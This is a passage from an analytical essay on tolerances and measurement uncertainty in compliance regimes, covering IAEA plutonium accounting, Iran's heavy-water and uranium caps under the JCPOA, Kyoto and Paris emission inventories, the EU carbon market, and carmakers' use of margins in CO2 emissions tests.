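Critics, including Miller in 1990 and Lyman in 2005, have concluded that the IAEA cannot meet its own goals at large bulk-handling plants. *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), from the University of Texas's Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, announced a study with the same finding and urged governments to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.

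The agency used to acknowledge the problem by setting a second, looser goal for each plant at 3.29σ, the loss that accounting could detect. It had dropped this goal from its criteria by 1991. Lyman reports that some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but suggests it could also have been a way to conceal embarrassing numbers. Governments would have learned more about Rokkasho from a published figure of 246 kg than from a goal of 8 kg that accounting could not meet.

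Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) attributes the agency's low expectations to its mandate. The agency's statute requires it to promote nuclear energy, and its standard agreement with countries requires it to avoid hampering their economic development or interfering unduly in the operation of plants. Shutting plants down every week to take stock would do both.

The IAEA says that accounting is one of several safeguards. It says that it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Since the 1990s, when it discovered undeclared nuclear activities in some countries, it has assessed each country as a whole. A government that wants to make a bomb from diverted plutonium must get it past the seals and cameras, take it to a secret workshop and turn it into metal. Inspectors may notice any of these steps, for example by checking whether a plant matches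 its declared design or by wiping surfaces for traces of plutonium.

Lyman replies that the agency's head of safeguards has admitted the agency cannot be sure of finding every secret site. He adds that a terrorist group might need only enough plutonium for one or two weapons, and might escape with it before anyone could respond.

The agency's answer is reasonable, but it means that detecting a small theft depends almost entirely on the other layers. Suppose they have an 80% chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg from the 8-tonne plant. Adding an annual balance with a 6% chance of an alarm raises the total only to about 81%. The balance is much more useful against a large theft. A diverter who evaded every seal and camera and took 263 kg in a year would still have a 95% chance of setting off the accounting alarm.

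## Iran's stockpile caps under the 2015 nuclear deal

Inspectors can account for material stored in tanks and cylinders more easily than for plutonium moving through a factory. In July 2015, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed to cap its stocks of two such stored materials, enriched uranium and heavy water, in exchange for sanctions relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, and the IAEA checked whether Iran complied.

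Neither the heavy-water cap nor the uranium cap had a stated tolerance. Iran exceeded the heavy-water cap twice in 2016, by less than 1% each time, and both incidents made international news. The uranium cap led to a dispute over much larger amounts, because the parties had to decide which uranium counted toward it.

### What the deal allowed

Iran enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, which raises the share of uranium-235. *Annex I* contains the deal's technical commitments (copy from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service). It limited Iran to 300 kg of this gas enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, for 15 years. Iran had to sell any surplus abroad or dilute it to the level of natural uranium.

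This cap was well below the amount needed for a bomb. The gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium, of which about 7.4 kg is uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. To reach 25 kg, Iran would have needed at least 1,000 kg of the gas. The cap therefore had a large guard band. Exceeding it by 1% would have added only about 70 grams of uranium-235.

The negotiators used looser wording for heavy water, which is useful in reactors whose spent fuel can supply plutonium for weapons. They estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes until it had rebuilt its reactor at Arak, and 90 tonnes after that. Iran was to make anything beyond its needs "available for export". Murphy (2016) called the 130-tonne figure a "soft limit" in the Reuters report *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*. On a literal reading, Iran could have kept more than 130 tonnes at home as long as the surplus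 was for sale.

Two days before the deal took effect, the parties narrowed this reading through the Joint Commission, the body that settled questions about how to apply the deal. On 14 January, the Joint Commission (2016) approved an Iranian plan to move all heavy water above 130 tonnes abroad at once and store it there until it was sold. The decision covered only the surplus at that date. A year later, Iran's envoy to the IAEA still disputed that Iran had to ship heavy water out before it had a buyer, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran*.

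The parties did write tolerances into other parts of the deal. For most types of centrifuge, they let the rotor's length differ from its declared value by up to 5%, its inner diameter by up to 2% and the casing's height by up to 10%.

### How the agency measured the stocks

Iran reported its stock and production of heavy water, and inspectors visited the production plant to check the reports. They counted weaker heavy water as the equivalent amount of reactor-grade product. They measured and sealed shipments before export and checked the quantity again at the destination.

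The agency added up the uranium in every chemical form and compared the total with the cap of 202.8 kg. It monitored enrichment continuously with instruments, used electronic seals, and could visit the Natanz enrichment plant daily on request.

Uranium inside equipment was harder to measure. A plant at Esfahan had turned enriched gas into oxide powder, and some uranium remained in its pipes and tanks. The IAEA's first report under the deal, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), included 20 to 40 kg that Iran considered recoverable from this plant. That 20 kg range is a tenth of the cap. The heavy-water excesses were much smaller relative to their limit.

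### The heavy-water excesses of 2016

| Date | Heavy water in Iran | Difference from 130 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2016 | 130.9 t | +0.9 t |
| 30 August 2016 | 126.5 t | −3.5 t |
| 25 October 2016 | 130.0 t | 0 |
| 8 November 2016 | 130.1 t | +0.1 t |
| 14 February 2017 | 124.2 t | −5.8 t |
| 17 November 2019 | 131.5 t | +1.5 t |

Iran was already preparing an export when it first exceeded the cap. Inspectors sealed 20 tonnes on 13 and 14 February, measured the total stock at 130.9 tonnes on 17 February, and on 24 February confirmed that the sealed 20 tonnes had left the country. The agency reported this without calling it a violation. According to a Reuters report carried by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, an American official said that Iran had "made no effort to hide anything".

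*IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016), published by FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, pointed out that the IAEA had not yet verified the quantity shipped. But inspectors had measured and sealed the shipment before it left, so little doubt remained.

The second excess was smaller, but Iran had more warning. According to the November edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), inspectors found 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. On 2 November the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, raised his concerns with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Six days later the stock was 130.1 tonnes. Iran then promised to export 5 tonnes and soon raised that to 11, as the IAEA (2016) reported in December. The shipment left Iran on 19 November, and inspectors verified it abroad on 6 December.

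Amano (2016) said in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to IAEA Board of Governors* that Iran had exceeded 130 tonnes for the second time, and that it was important to avoid such situations in future "in order to maintain international confidence". A State Department spokesman (2016) said that Iran had "slightly exceeded" its limit.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, was harsher. Its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* called the excess a violation without a justified reason, since Iran could have poured the surplus into a river. It also criticised Iran for continuing production after reaching the cap. Production appears to have at least slowed. Between 30 August and 25 October the stock grew by an average of about 0.9 tonnes every two weeks, but in the next two weeks it grew by no more than 0.2 tonnes,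 allowing for rounding.

The agency's reports gave no margin of error for these readings. If the standard deviation was 0.1%, or 0.13 tonnes, a stock of exactly 130 tonnes would have produced a reading of 130.1 or more about one time in five, so the November reading alone was barely distinguishable from compliance. With the same error, the February reading would have been almost seven standard deviations over the cap, too far for measurement error to explain.

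Neither excess brought Iran closer to a bomb. Iran had already removed the Arak reactor's core vessel and made it unusable, so it had no working reactor there that could use the extra heavy water. Even the rebuilt reactor would need only about 60 to 70 tonnes.

A larger disagreement was over whether to count heavy water that Iran had exported but not yet sold. In early 2017 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* added the 11 exported tonnes to the 124.2 tonnes in Iran, for a total of 135.2 tonnes, which was over the limit. The 11 tonnes were 110 times the excess of November 2016.

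### Uranium that did not count

The annex excluded some uranium from the 300 kg, mainly in finished fuel for reactors. On 6 January 2016, ten days before the deal took effect, the Joint Commission excluded more. Its decisions, collected in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l'Agence* (2017), covered:

- solid, liquid and sludge waste containing low-enriched uranium that the parties judged unrecoverable
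- contamination in laboratories that had handled uranium enriched to nearly 20%
- laboratory standards and samples, including calibration devices with up to 6 kg of uranium enriched to 5% and up to 1 kg enriched to nearly 20%

Only the last of these was a numerical de minimis allowance. The exclusion for waste had no upper limit, although Iran had to store the waste under IAEA safeguards and, for 15 years, could not build or run a plant to recover the uranium. When the parties agreed on the deal, Iran had more than 100 kg of waste containing low-enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016).

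The decisions of January 2016 did not cover the uranium in the pipes at Esfahan, so it still counted toward the 300 kg limit. In July 2016 Russia's envoy in Vienna told the news agency TASS that the uranium found in the pipes exceeded that limit. Four months later the IAEA reported that Iran's total stock was below the limit but that it was still discussing with Iran how much uranium was in the pipes, so the finding of compliance depended partly on an unsettled estimate.

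The Joint Commission (2017) resolved the matter on 10 January with a physical test. Iran would flush the equipment with depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, until what came out was no richer than natural uranium. Whatever remained inside would then count as unrecoverable. Iran had to dilute any enriched uranium it flushed out. For up to 120 days, neither this material nor the uranium in the pipes would count towards the cap.

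The decision gave Iran much more room under the cap. Abbas Araqchi, Iran's chief negotiator on the issue, said that Iran could now enrich more uranium, according to Tasnim's *Diplomat*, an Iranian news report that cites an estimate of 100 kg for the material in the pipes. Ynetnews reported that Iran had recently been close to the cap, but that by late February the counted stock was roughly half the permitted amount.

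### The charge of secret loopholes

The Joint Commission did not announce its early decisions. The deal made the commission's work confidential unless its members agreed otherwise, and the Obama administration briefed Congress only in private. *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 2016), a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, disclosed several of them that September. It cited an unnamed senior official who said that without the exemptions some Iranian facilities would not have complied when the deal began.

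Albright and Stricker warned that the exempted uranium could still be dangerous. A government racing to build a bomb might recover uranium that looked worthless in normal times, and the chemistry was usually straightforward. They described the storage of unsold heavy water in Oman, where Iran still controlled it, as a loophole that let Iran produce more than the cap allowed. They also objected that the parties were weakening a public agreement in private, without giving a public reason for the secrecy.

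The parties released the decisions in December 2016. The EU's covering letter described them as clarifications. Iran's Foreign Ministry said it was publishing them to prevent "baseless reports", according to the state news agency IRNA (2016). The parties published the decision on the Esfahan plant within days of adopting it. The Institute for Science and International Security still doubted that flushing the pipes would make the remaining uranium unrecoverable.

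The complaint that the exemptions were secret was stronger than the complaint that they were dangerous. If Iran had held its full 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas and recovered another 100 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, it would have had about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity. But in September 2016 nobody outside the governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency could do this calculation, because the exempted amounts were unpublished. The word "clarification" also understated decisions that Iran apparently needed to be in compliance at the start.

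### The declared breaches of 2019

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments openly. The parties still hoped to reduce Iran's stocks by export, and at the end of June 2019 the Joint Commission asked experts to find practical ways to do so, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint Commission discusses practical solutions to Iran deal* (2019). In July Iran took its uranium stock past 300 kg and started enriching above 3.67%, as it had announced it would.

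On 16 November 2019 Iran told the IAEA that its stock of heavy water had passed 130 tonnes. Inspectors measured 131.5 tonnes the next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran breaches another nuclear deal cap*. The excess was only 0.6 tonnes larger than in February 2016, but in 2016 Iran was already preparing a shipment that would correct it, and inspectors had sealed the heavy water for export. In 2019 Iran was deliberately withdrawing from the limits. Inspectors could have learned little about this difference from an alarm line, but it was obvious from Iran's statements.

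Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether on 23 February 2021. The IAEA (2025) reported that since then Iran had not let it monitor heavy water production or stocks, so it could no longer check the cap on those stocks.

### Whether a tolerance band would have helped

The 2016 excesses are the best evidence that a cap without a tolerance band can make a trivial excess a political issue. News that Iran held 130.1 tonnes of heavy water broke on 9 November, the day after Americans elected Donald Trump, who had promised to undo the deal. Reporters immediately asked the State Department whether Iran was still complying. Nothing suggests that the extra 100 kg caused the American withdrawal 18 months later, but it gave critics a second violation to cite.

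The same record can also support a strict cap. The two excesses were 0.7% and 0.08% of the cap, and Iran corrected them 7 and 11 days after inspectors measured them. After the second, it exported more than twice what it had first offered and stayed at or below 130 tonnes until at least February 2017. But two episodes are weak evidence, and Iran had other reasons to cooperate. It wanted to keep its sanctions relief, and it could earn money from exports, including 32 tonnes that the US Department of Energy bought.

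A tolerance of 1%, or 1.3 tonnes, would have covered both excesses. But Iran let its stock rise to exactly 130.0 tonnes and kept producing, so it might well have treated 131.3 tonnes as the new cap. Iran could have stayed under the original cap by keeping its own guard band. If it had arranged each export when the stock reached 128 tonnes, it would have had about four weeks to complete the shipment, even while producing 25 tonnes a year, the rate the plant reportedly reached for several months.

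A time limit on any excess would suit this kind of stock better than a higher cap, because production adds a little every day while exports remove many tonnes at once. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, expected the same problem with uranium because Iran would have to accumulate enough for a commercial shipment. The parties could have allowed a small excess for 30 days if Iran had already notified the agency of an export. They would also have needed to limit how often Iran could use this allowance, or it could have stayed above the cap for most of the year.

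The strict limit on heavy water probably did more good than harm, since Iran exceeded it only by tiny amounts and the damage was mostly embarrassment. The uranium limit was looser than it looked. Iran stayed under 300 kg on paper partly because the parties agreed not to count some of its uranium.

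## Emission cuts smaller than the uncertainty of the inventory

Inspectors could measure Iran's heavy water because it sat in tanks, but greenhouse gases leave a country through millions of chimneys, exhaust pipes, rubbish tips and cows. Governments therefore calculate their national emissions instead of metering them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, adopted under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), set the first legally binding limits on these calculated totals. Industrialised countries were to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Greenhouse gas inventories and additional information* (2017), a compilation of the rules.

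The countries agreed to cut emissions before most of them knew how accurate their emission totals were. By 2002 only six had published an uncertainty assessment or were about to, and the errors were much larger than the cuts they had promised.

### How a country calculates its emissions

To calculate emissions from each source, the compilers of a national inventory multiply activity data (how much of something happened) by an emission factor (the amount of gas released per unit of activity). If a country has a million dairy cows and each belches 100 kg of methane a year, that source emits 100,000 tonnes of methane a year. The compilers then convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming and add up the results.

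The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, writes the methods. Its convention is to state uncertainty as half the width of the 95% range, in per cent, as the GHG Management Institute explains. An uncertainty of 10% therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5%. If the errors are independent, two formulas combine them:

- for one source, U = √(U_A² + U_F²), where U_A is the uncertainty of the activity data and U_F that of the emission factor
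- for the total, U = √((U₁E₁)² + (U₂E₂)² + …) / (E₁ + E₂ + …), where E₁, E₂ and so on are the emissions of each source

If the number of cows is uncertain by 7% and the methane per cow by 40%, the methane estimate is uncertain by about 41%, so counting the cows more carefully would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

These formulas assume that errors follow a bell curve, and they work poorly when errors persist from one year to the next. The alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for every emission factor and activity level, recalculates the inventory, and repeats this thousands of times. IPCC (2006) describes how to do this for a year's emissions and for the change between two years.

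The uncertainty differs enormously between gases. The Kyoto rules in UNFCCC's *Criteria for cases of failure to submit information* sort sources into bands, based on IPCC figures and, where those were missing, on expert judgement:

| Source | Uncertainty of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from all fuel, calculated from national fuel supply | 10% or less |
| Carbon dioxide from cement | 10–30% |
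| Methane from the digestion of livestock | 30–50% |
| Fluorinated gases from refrigeration, foams and similar uses | 50–100% |
| Methane from coal mining | over 100% |
| Nitrous oxide from farm soils | over 100% |

These are default values from 2005, and a country that makes its own measurements can reduce the uncertainty. IPCC (2019) gives an example of a more detailed method that lowers the uncertainty of a source.

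The following invented country emits 100 units in total. Its uncertainties are the representative values that the Kyoto rules assign to the bands.

| Gas | Emissions | Uncertainty | Uncertainty in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fuel | 80 | 7% | 5.6 |
| Methane | 12 | 40% | 4.8 |
| Nitrous oxide | 6 | 150% | 9.0 |
| Fluorinated gases | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 11.7% | 11.7 |

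Nitrous oxide makes up 6% of the emissions but causes most of the uncertainty. If the country reduced the uncertainty of its fuel figures from 7% to 2%, the uncertainty of the total would fall only to 10.4%. Halving the uncertainty of nitrous oxide would lower it to 8.8%.

### Level and trend

A promised 5% cut in emissions may be possible to check even when the total for a single year is uncertain by 10% or more. The cut is the difference between two years' totals, so if the compilers make the same mistake in both, most of the error cancels.

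Suppose a country's true emissions fall from 100 to 95, and its emission factor is 10% too high throughout. It reports 110 and then 104.5. Both figures are 10% too high, but the reported cut is still exactly 5%. Kyoto's limits benefited from this because each country's allowance for 2008 to 2012, called its assigned amount, was a fixed percentage of its own base-year emissions, multiplied by five. SALT II also compared a new quantity with an old one, but the Americans had estimated the SS-13 and the SS-25 from different data, so there was no common error to cancel.

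The general formula for the standard deviation of the change is

σ_change = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of the two years. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. The table takes a base year of 100, a later year of 95, and a σ of 10% in each, which the IPCC would report as an uncertainty of about 20%. The last two columns use the same σ. They give the chance that a country with unchanged emissions would appear to have cut them by 5 units or more, and the smallest cut that inspectors could reliably detect with both error rates at 5%.

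| Correlation | σ of the change | No cut, but 5 or more reported | Smallest cut reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 36% | 42 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 13% | 15 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.02% | 4.7 |

Only the bottom row would allow anyone to verify a 5% cut from one pair of years. With a σ of 5% instead of 10%, the values in the second column fall to 6.9, 2.2 and 0.7.

A very high correlation is plausible for carbon dioxide from fuel. The carbon in a tonne of coal from the same mines changes little from year to year, and the same office collects the fuel statistics. Suppose the invented country reports a fall in fuel emissions from 80 to 75 units and no other change. If its fuel statistics have an independent uncertainty of 2% each year and all other errors are the same in both years, the cut of 5 units is uncertain by only about 2.2 units, although the total is uncertain by 11.7 units.

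The result is very different if the country cuts nitrous oxide instead, from 6 units to 1, because the doubtful emission factor then applies to the whole cut. If the true factor is half the assumed one, emissions fell by 2.5 units from a true total of 97, a cut of 2.6%. The uncertainty of a trend therefore depends on which emissions are cut, so two countries with equally accurate inventories can report cuts of very different reliability.

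Errors in different years also become less correlated when compilers change their method. If they adopt an emission factor that is 5% lower and apply it only to recent years, the inventory shows a 5% cut that never took place. The remedy is to recalculate every earlier year with the new method. But under the Kyoto Protocol, once an adjusted base-year estimate had gone into a country's assigned amount, no later revision could replace it. If the country in the invented inventory had such an estimate and then found that its methane emissions were 10% higher than it had thought, its reported current emissions would have risen by about 1.2 units, a quarter of the promised cut, with no increase in its assigned amount.

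Sometimes the true emission factor changes while the inventory keeps the old one. Catalytic converters, for example, raised the nitrous oxide that cars emitted per unit of fuel, and reviewers following UNFCCC guidance allow for this. Former communist countries had a related problem, because a planned economy's statistical office and its successor twenty years later were unlikely to make the same mistakes.

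Nobody observes ρ directly, so the compilers infer it from how they made the two estimates. The smallest detectable cut depends heavily on that judgement. In the table, it falls by two-thirds when ρ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, though either value could be described as "very high".

The cuts have since grown, so the argument is less pressing. UNFCCC (2026) reports that emissions have fallen by 45.1% in industrialised countries that were moving from planned to market economies, and by 19.3% in the others. If a single country reported a fall of 19.3%, with a σ of 10% and a correlation of 0.9, the fall would be more than four standard deviations from zero. Definitions now matter more. Including forests and other land use raises the two figures to 60.5% and 23.6%. For the second group, that is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole cut Kyoto first required.

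### Waiting longer or cutting further

Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis worried from the start that nobody could verify Kyoto's cuts. In *Verification Times Underlying the Kyoto Protocol*, Jonas, Nilsson and colleagues (1999) calculated how long a change in emissions has to continue before it exceeds the uncertainty. In a simple version of the calculation, a cut of 5 units between 1990 and 2010 is a quarter of a unit a year. If the uncertainty is 10 units, the change takes 40 years to exceed it, until 2030, long after the treaty period has ended. If the compilers can use the uncertainty of the trend instead, say 2.2 units, the change exceeds it in nine years.

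Jonas and Nilsson (2004) worked on the reverse question of how well a country must know its emissions to detect a given change by a given date. In the same simple version, detecting the 5-unit cut by 2010 requires an uncertainty below 5 units.

Nahorski, Jęda and Jonas (2003) proposed another approach, in which countries would undershoot their targets by enough to limit the risk that true emissions are too high to a stated level. This margin is a guard band whose width depends on the quality of the inventory. Suppose the target is a 5% cut, σ is 10% in each year, and the parties accept a 5% risk. A country whose errors are uncorrelated between the two years would have to report a cut of about 25%. With a correlation of 0.9 it would have to report 12%, and with 0.99 about 7%. If the parties accepted a 30% risk, the required cut at a correlation of 0.9 would fall from 12% to about 7%.

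The strictest version combined undershooting with the verification time. *Preparatory Signal Detection for the EU Member States Under EU Burden Sharing* (Jonas, Nilsson and colleagues, 2004) applied it to the emissions EU members reported for 1990 to 2002.

Undershooting protects the atmosphere rather than the emitter and gives governments a reason to improve their measurements. But governments had negotiated their percentage targets without it, and it would have required a country with many cattle and fertilised fields to cut more than one that mostly burns fuel, only because agricultural emissions are harder to measure. Each country also estimates its own uncertainty, so a government that admitted to 20% would have needed a larger cut than one that claimed 5%. Unless someone else checked the estimates, the rule would have rewarded overconfidence.

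As late as 2008, nobody had thoroughly compared the rival techniques, even though they performed differently and could lead to different policies. Some techniques also relied on the assumption that the relative uncertainty of a country's emissions would be the same in the target year as at the time of the analysis. The strongest practical objection is probably that correlation between errors in different years already solves much of the problem for carbon dioxide from fuel, the largest source in most industrialised countries. A guard band based on the uncertainty of the level of emissions would have been far larger than the uncertainty of the trend justified.

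### How Kyoto dealt with doubtful inventories

The Kyoto Protocol required countries to estimate the uncertainty in their inventories but did not make compliance depend on it. A country complied if its inventory total did not exceed its assigned amount, adjusted for any units it had traded, and there was no tolerance band. This resembles a counting rule, because the parties agreed to treat a properly compiled inventory as the true figure. They then put their effort into making sure that each country had followed the method.

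Teams of foreign experts reviewed each inventory. They could replace a country's estimate only if it was missing or the country had departed from IPCC methods, so an honest estimate with an uncertainty of 150% was safe. The country also had several chances to respond:

1. Within 25 weeks of the due date, the team sent a list of problems.
2. The country had six weeks to answer or to submit better estimates.
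3. The team then had eight weeks to calculate its own figure, called an adjustment, and put it in a draft report.
4. The country had four weeks to accept or reject it. A disagreement went to the Protocol's Compliance Committee.

The adjustment was deliberately unfavourable. The team first made a plain estimate, normally from the IPCC's default method, and then multiplied it by a "conservativeness factor" that grew with the uncertainty:

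| Uncertainty of the item | Factor for a treaty year | Factor for the base year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10–30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 30–50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 50–100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

Suppose a country failed to report methane from its livestock, and the team estimated it at 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The team would count this as 11.2 million tonnes if the gap was in a treaty year, but as only 8.9 million if it was in the base year. With a target of 95% of base-year emissions, counting 1.1 million tonnes less in the base year would reduce the country's allowance by about 5.2 million tonnes over five years.

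The factors come from the 75th percentile of the likely range, or the 25th for the base year. True emissions would still exceed the adjusted figure about one time in four. Reducing that risk to one in twenty would require a factor of about 1.36 for livestock methane instead of 1.12. The penalty was therefore mild, and a country could undo it by submitting an acceptable estimate no later than its inventory for 2012. But a team could not reduce a treaty-year estimate below the figure the country had submitted, even if it thought that figure was too high.

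Countries with very poor inventories also lost the right to use the Protocol's carbon markets. Under the UNFCCC reporting rules, a country failed the test if any of these applied:

- it submitted its inventory more than six weeks late
- it left out a source that had accounted for 7% or more of its emissions
- adjustments raised its total by more than 7% in any single year
- the yearly percentages added up to more than 20 at any point in the treaty period
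- reviewers adjusted the same major source, worth at least 2% of emissions, three years running, unless the country had asked for help in advance and was receiving it

The fourth rule catches repeated small failures that a yearly limit alone would miss. A country with adjustments of 6.9% every year would never break the 7% rule, but its running sum would reach 20.7 in the third year, above the limit of 20. Over five years, that limit allowed an average of at most 4% a year. The second treaty period, from 2013 to 2020, lasted eight years but kept the same limit, which reduced the permitted average to 2.5%.

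A persistent adjustment of 4% would be nearly as large as the original cut of 5%, but the country would gain nothing from it, because only the adjusted total counted. The 7% and the 20 were tolerances for errors in a country's accounts and did not allow it to emit more.

Under the equivalent rule for forests, a country could not claim credit for a forest activity in a given year if the adjustment exceeded half the sum of all the activity's components. The stated limit was 9%, but the UNFCCC formula divided the size of the adjustment by that sum and then multiplied by 0.18, because land use was on average about 18% as large as countries' other emissions.

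Gains and losses were also separate components. A forest that absorbed 60 units and lost 50 would have a net removal of 10 units but components totaling 110. Reviewers could change the net figure by up to 55 units, more than five times the country's claimed removal, and the country could still claim credit for whatever remained.

### Tolerances under Paris and in the EU carbon market

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets, so the common rules mostly concern reporting. These rules, set out in UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*, include a de minimis allowance that lets a country mark a source as "not estimated" if its emissions would be insignificant. Such an allowance needs a cap on the combined amount as well as on each source. With only a hypothetical cap of 0.1% of the national total on each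 source, a country that omitted 30 sources could leave out 3%.

Reviewers look for these omissions and run several other checks. In its review of Estonia's inventory, UNFCCC (2025) flagged any fuel for which two calculations of energy use or carbon dioxide differed by more than 5%. One calculation adds up the fuel burned by power stations, factories, vehicles and other users. The other starts from the national supply, which is production plus imports, minus exports and additions to stock. A larger difference leads to questions but is not itself a violation, as with the 15% threshold in CFE inspections. The check is good at finding missing fuel, but it would miss an error in the carbon content if both calculations used the same figure.

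The EU's emissions trading system sets its tolerances plant by plant. Power stations and factories must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so errors cost someone money. The monitoring regulation sets tiers for how accurately plants must measure the fuel they burn, from an uncertainty of 7.5% in the lowest tier to 1.5% in the highest, and larger plants normally have to meet higher tiers. Operators can use rougher estimates for very small flows of fuel. Governments may leave out plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year, provided they regulate them in some other way.

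An independent auditor checks each plant's annual report against a materiality level, the size of error that would make the report unacceptable. This level is 5% of reported emissions for most plants and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes. For a power station that emits 10 million tonnes, 2% is 200,000 tonnes, worth €14 million at €70 a tonne. To discourage operators from treating this margin as free emissions, the rules require them to correct every error the auditor finds, however small, so the materiality level applies only to errors that remain uncorrected.

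This design seems better than a tolerance band that forgives known errors, but it still depends on the auditor finding them. If 100 equal plants each have an independent uncertainty of 5%, their total is uncertain by only 0.5%. But if every operator deliberately reports figures 5% too low, much as carmakers learned to use the permitted margins in vehicle tests, the total is also 5% too low.

### Checking the inventory against the air

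All these rules test whether a country did its calculation properly, but measurements of the air can test whether the result is right. Instruments on tall masts, aircraft or satellites record the concentration of a gas, and scientists use a weather model to calculate where the air came from and how much gas it must have picked up on the way.

The method works best for gases with few natural sources. British researchers used it on HFC-134a, a coolant used in car air conditioners, and concluded that the national inventory's figure for 2010 was almost twice what the air measurements implied. They suspected that the inventory made wrong assumptions about how often garages refill the systems. The error counted against the country and amounted to less than 1% of its total emissions, which may be why nobody had noticed it from the totals.

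In 2018, researchers estimated that the American oil and gas industry had emitted about 60% more methane in 2015 than the official inventory reported. They combined measurements at individual sites and checked them against aircraft data. A few large leaks from faulty equipment can produce much of the gas, and an average emission factor based on normal operation easily misses them.

Both gaps are far larger than a 5% cut, but a gap in one year shows an error in the reported level of emissions, which may not affect the trend. If the American inventory had been too low by the same proportion every year, its percentage trend would still have been correct. To test the trend, scientists need comparable measurements from the base year, but in 1990 many gases and regions had no dense monitoring network. Atmospheric measurements are most useful for checking the gases with the worst inventories. They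 are least useful for carbon dioxide from fuel, which accounts for most of the promised cuts, because plants and soils absorb and release so much of the same gas that a cut of a few per cent is difficult to see in the air.

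## How carmakers and fishing fleets used permitted margins

European regulators allow margins for error in car emissions tests, fishing logbooks and speed enforcement. Outsiders could often check whether people exploited these margins by comparing the official figures with a second measurement. Carmakers heavily exploited the leeway in their emissions tests, although the stated tolerance was probably a small part of that leeway. Some Swedish crews in the Baltic misreported their catches by far more than a 10% margin on each species would allow. On one Finnish road, most drivers did not use a generous speed tolerance, but speeds still fell when the authorities reduced it.

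### Official and real CO2 emissions

A new car model's official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions used to come from a laboratory test called the NEDC, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. A United Nations rule, UNECE's *Regulation No 101* (2012), governed the measurement. The manufacturer declared a value, and the authorities accepted it unless the measured value exceeded it by more than a permitted tolerance. With a tolerance of 4%, for example, a manufacturer could declare 125 g/km for a car that measured 130, and it could use the tolerance in its own favour every time.

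Manufacturers had good reason to declare a low CO2 value, because governments used it for consumer information, CO2 limits and car taxes. They could also lower the measured value itself. To set the resistance of the rollers used in the test, a manufacturer measures how much the air and the tyres slow the car on a test track. TNO (2012), a study by a Dutch research institute, lists ways to reduce this result, such as optimising the wheel alignment and choosing a track with a favourable surface and slope.

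TNO tested five cars with the manufacturers' own roller settings and found CO2 emissions that averaged 12% above the declared values. Realistic settings added about another 11%, for a total of about 24%. A 4% tolerance would explain only a third of the first gap and none of the second. Five cars are a small sample, but the results suggest that test conditions mattered much more than the tolerance.

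Larger studies used fuel records from ordinary drivers. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official values with tests by the German motoring club ADAC and with the fuel use that thousands of drivers reported on spritmonitor.de (ICCT, 2012). ICCT (2013) used several datasets on private and company cars in different European countries. On average, real emissions exceeded official ones by less than 10% in 2001 and by about 25% in 2011. People who record their fuel use may not be typical drivers, but that cannot explain a widening gap if they differ from typical drivers in the same way every year.

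According to Zemo Partnership's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*, TNO attributed at least a third of the recorded fall in CO2 emissions, or 9 g/km, to the way manufacturers used the test procedures. In Germany, official emissions fell by 15% between 2001 and 2010, but drivers reported an improvement of only 7%.

Some of the gap has causes other than manufacturers exploiting the test. Drivers use air conditioning more than they used to, and some technologies save more fuel in the test than on the road. Switching the engine off at a standstill, for instance, saves little fuel on a motorway. TNO (2016) warns that evidence of some manufacturers exploiting the test for some models does not extend to all vehicles. It also attributes the small gap of earlier years to coincidence rather than to a realistic test. If so, the growth of the gap since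 2001 overstates how much manufacturers learned to exploit the test.

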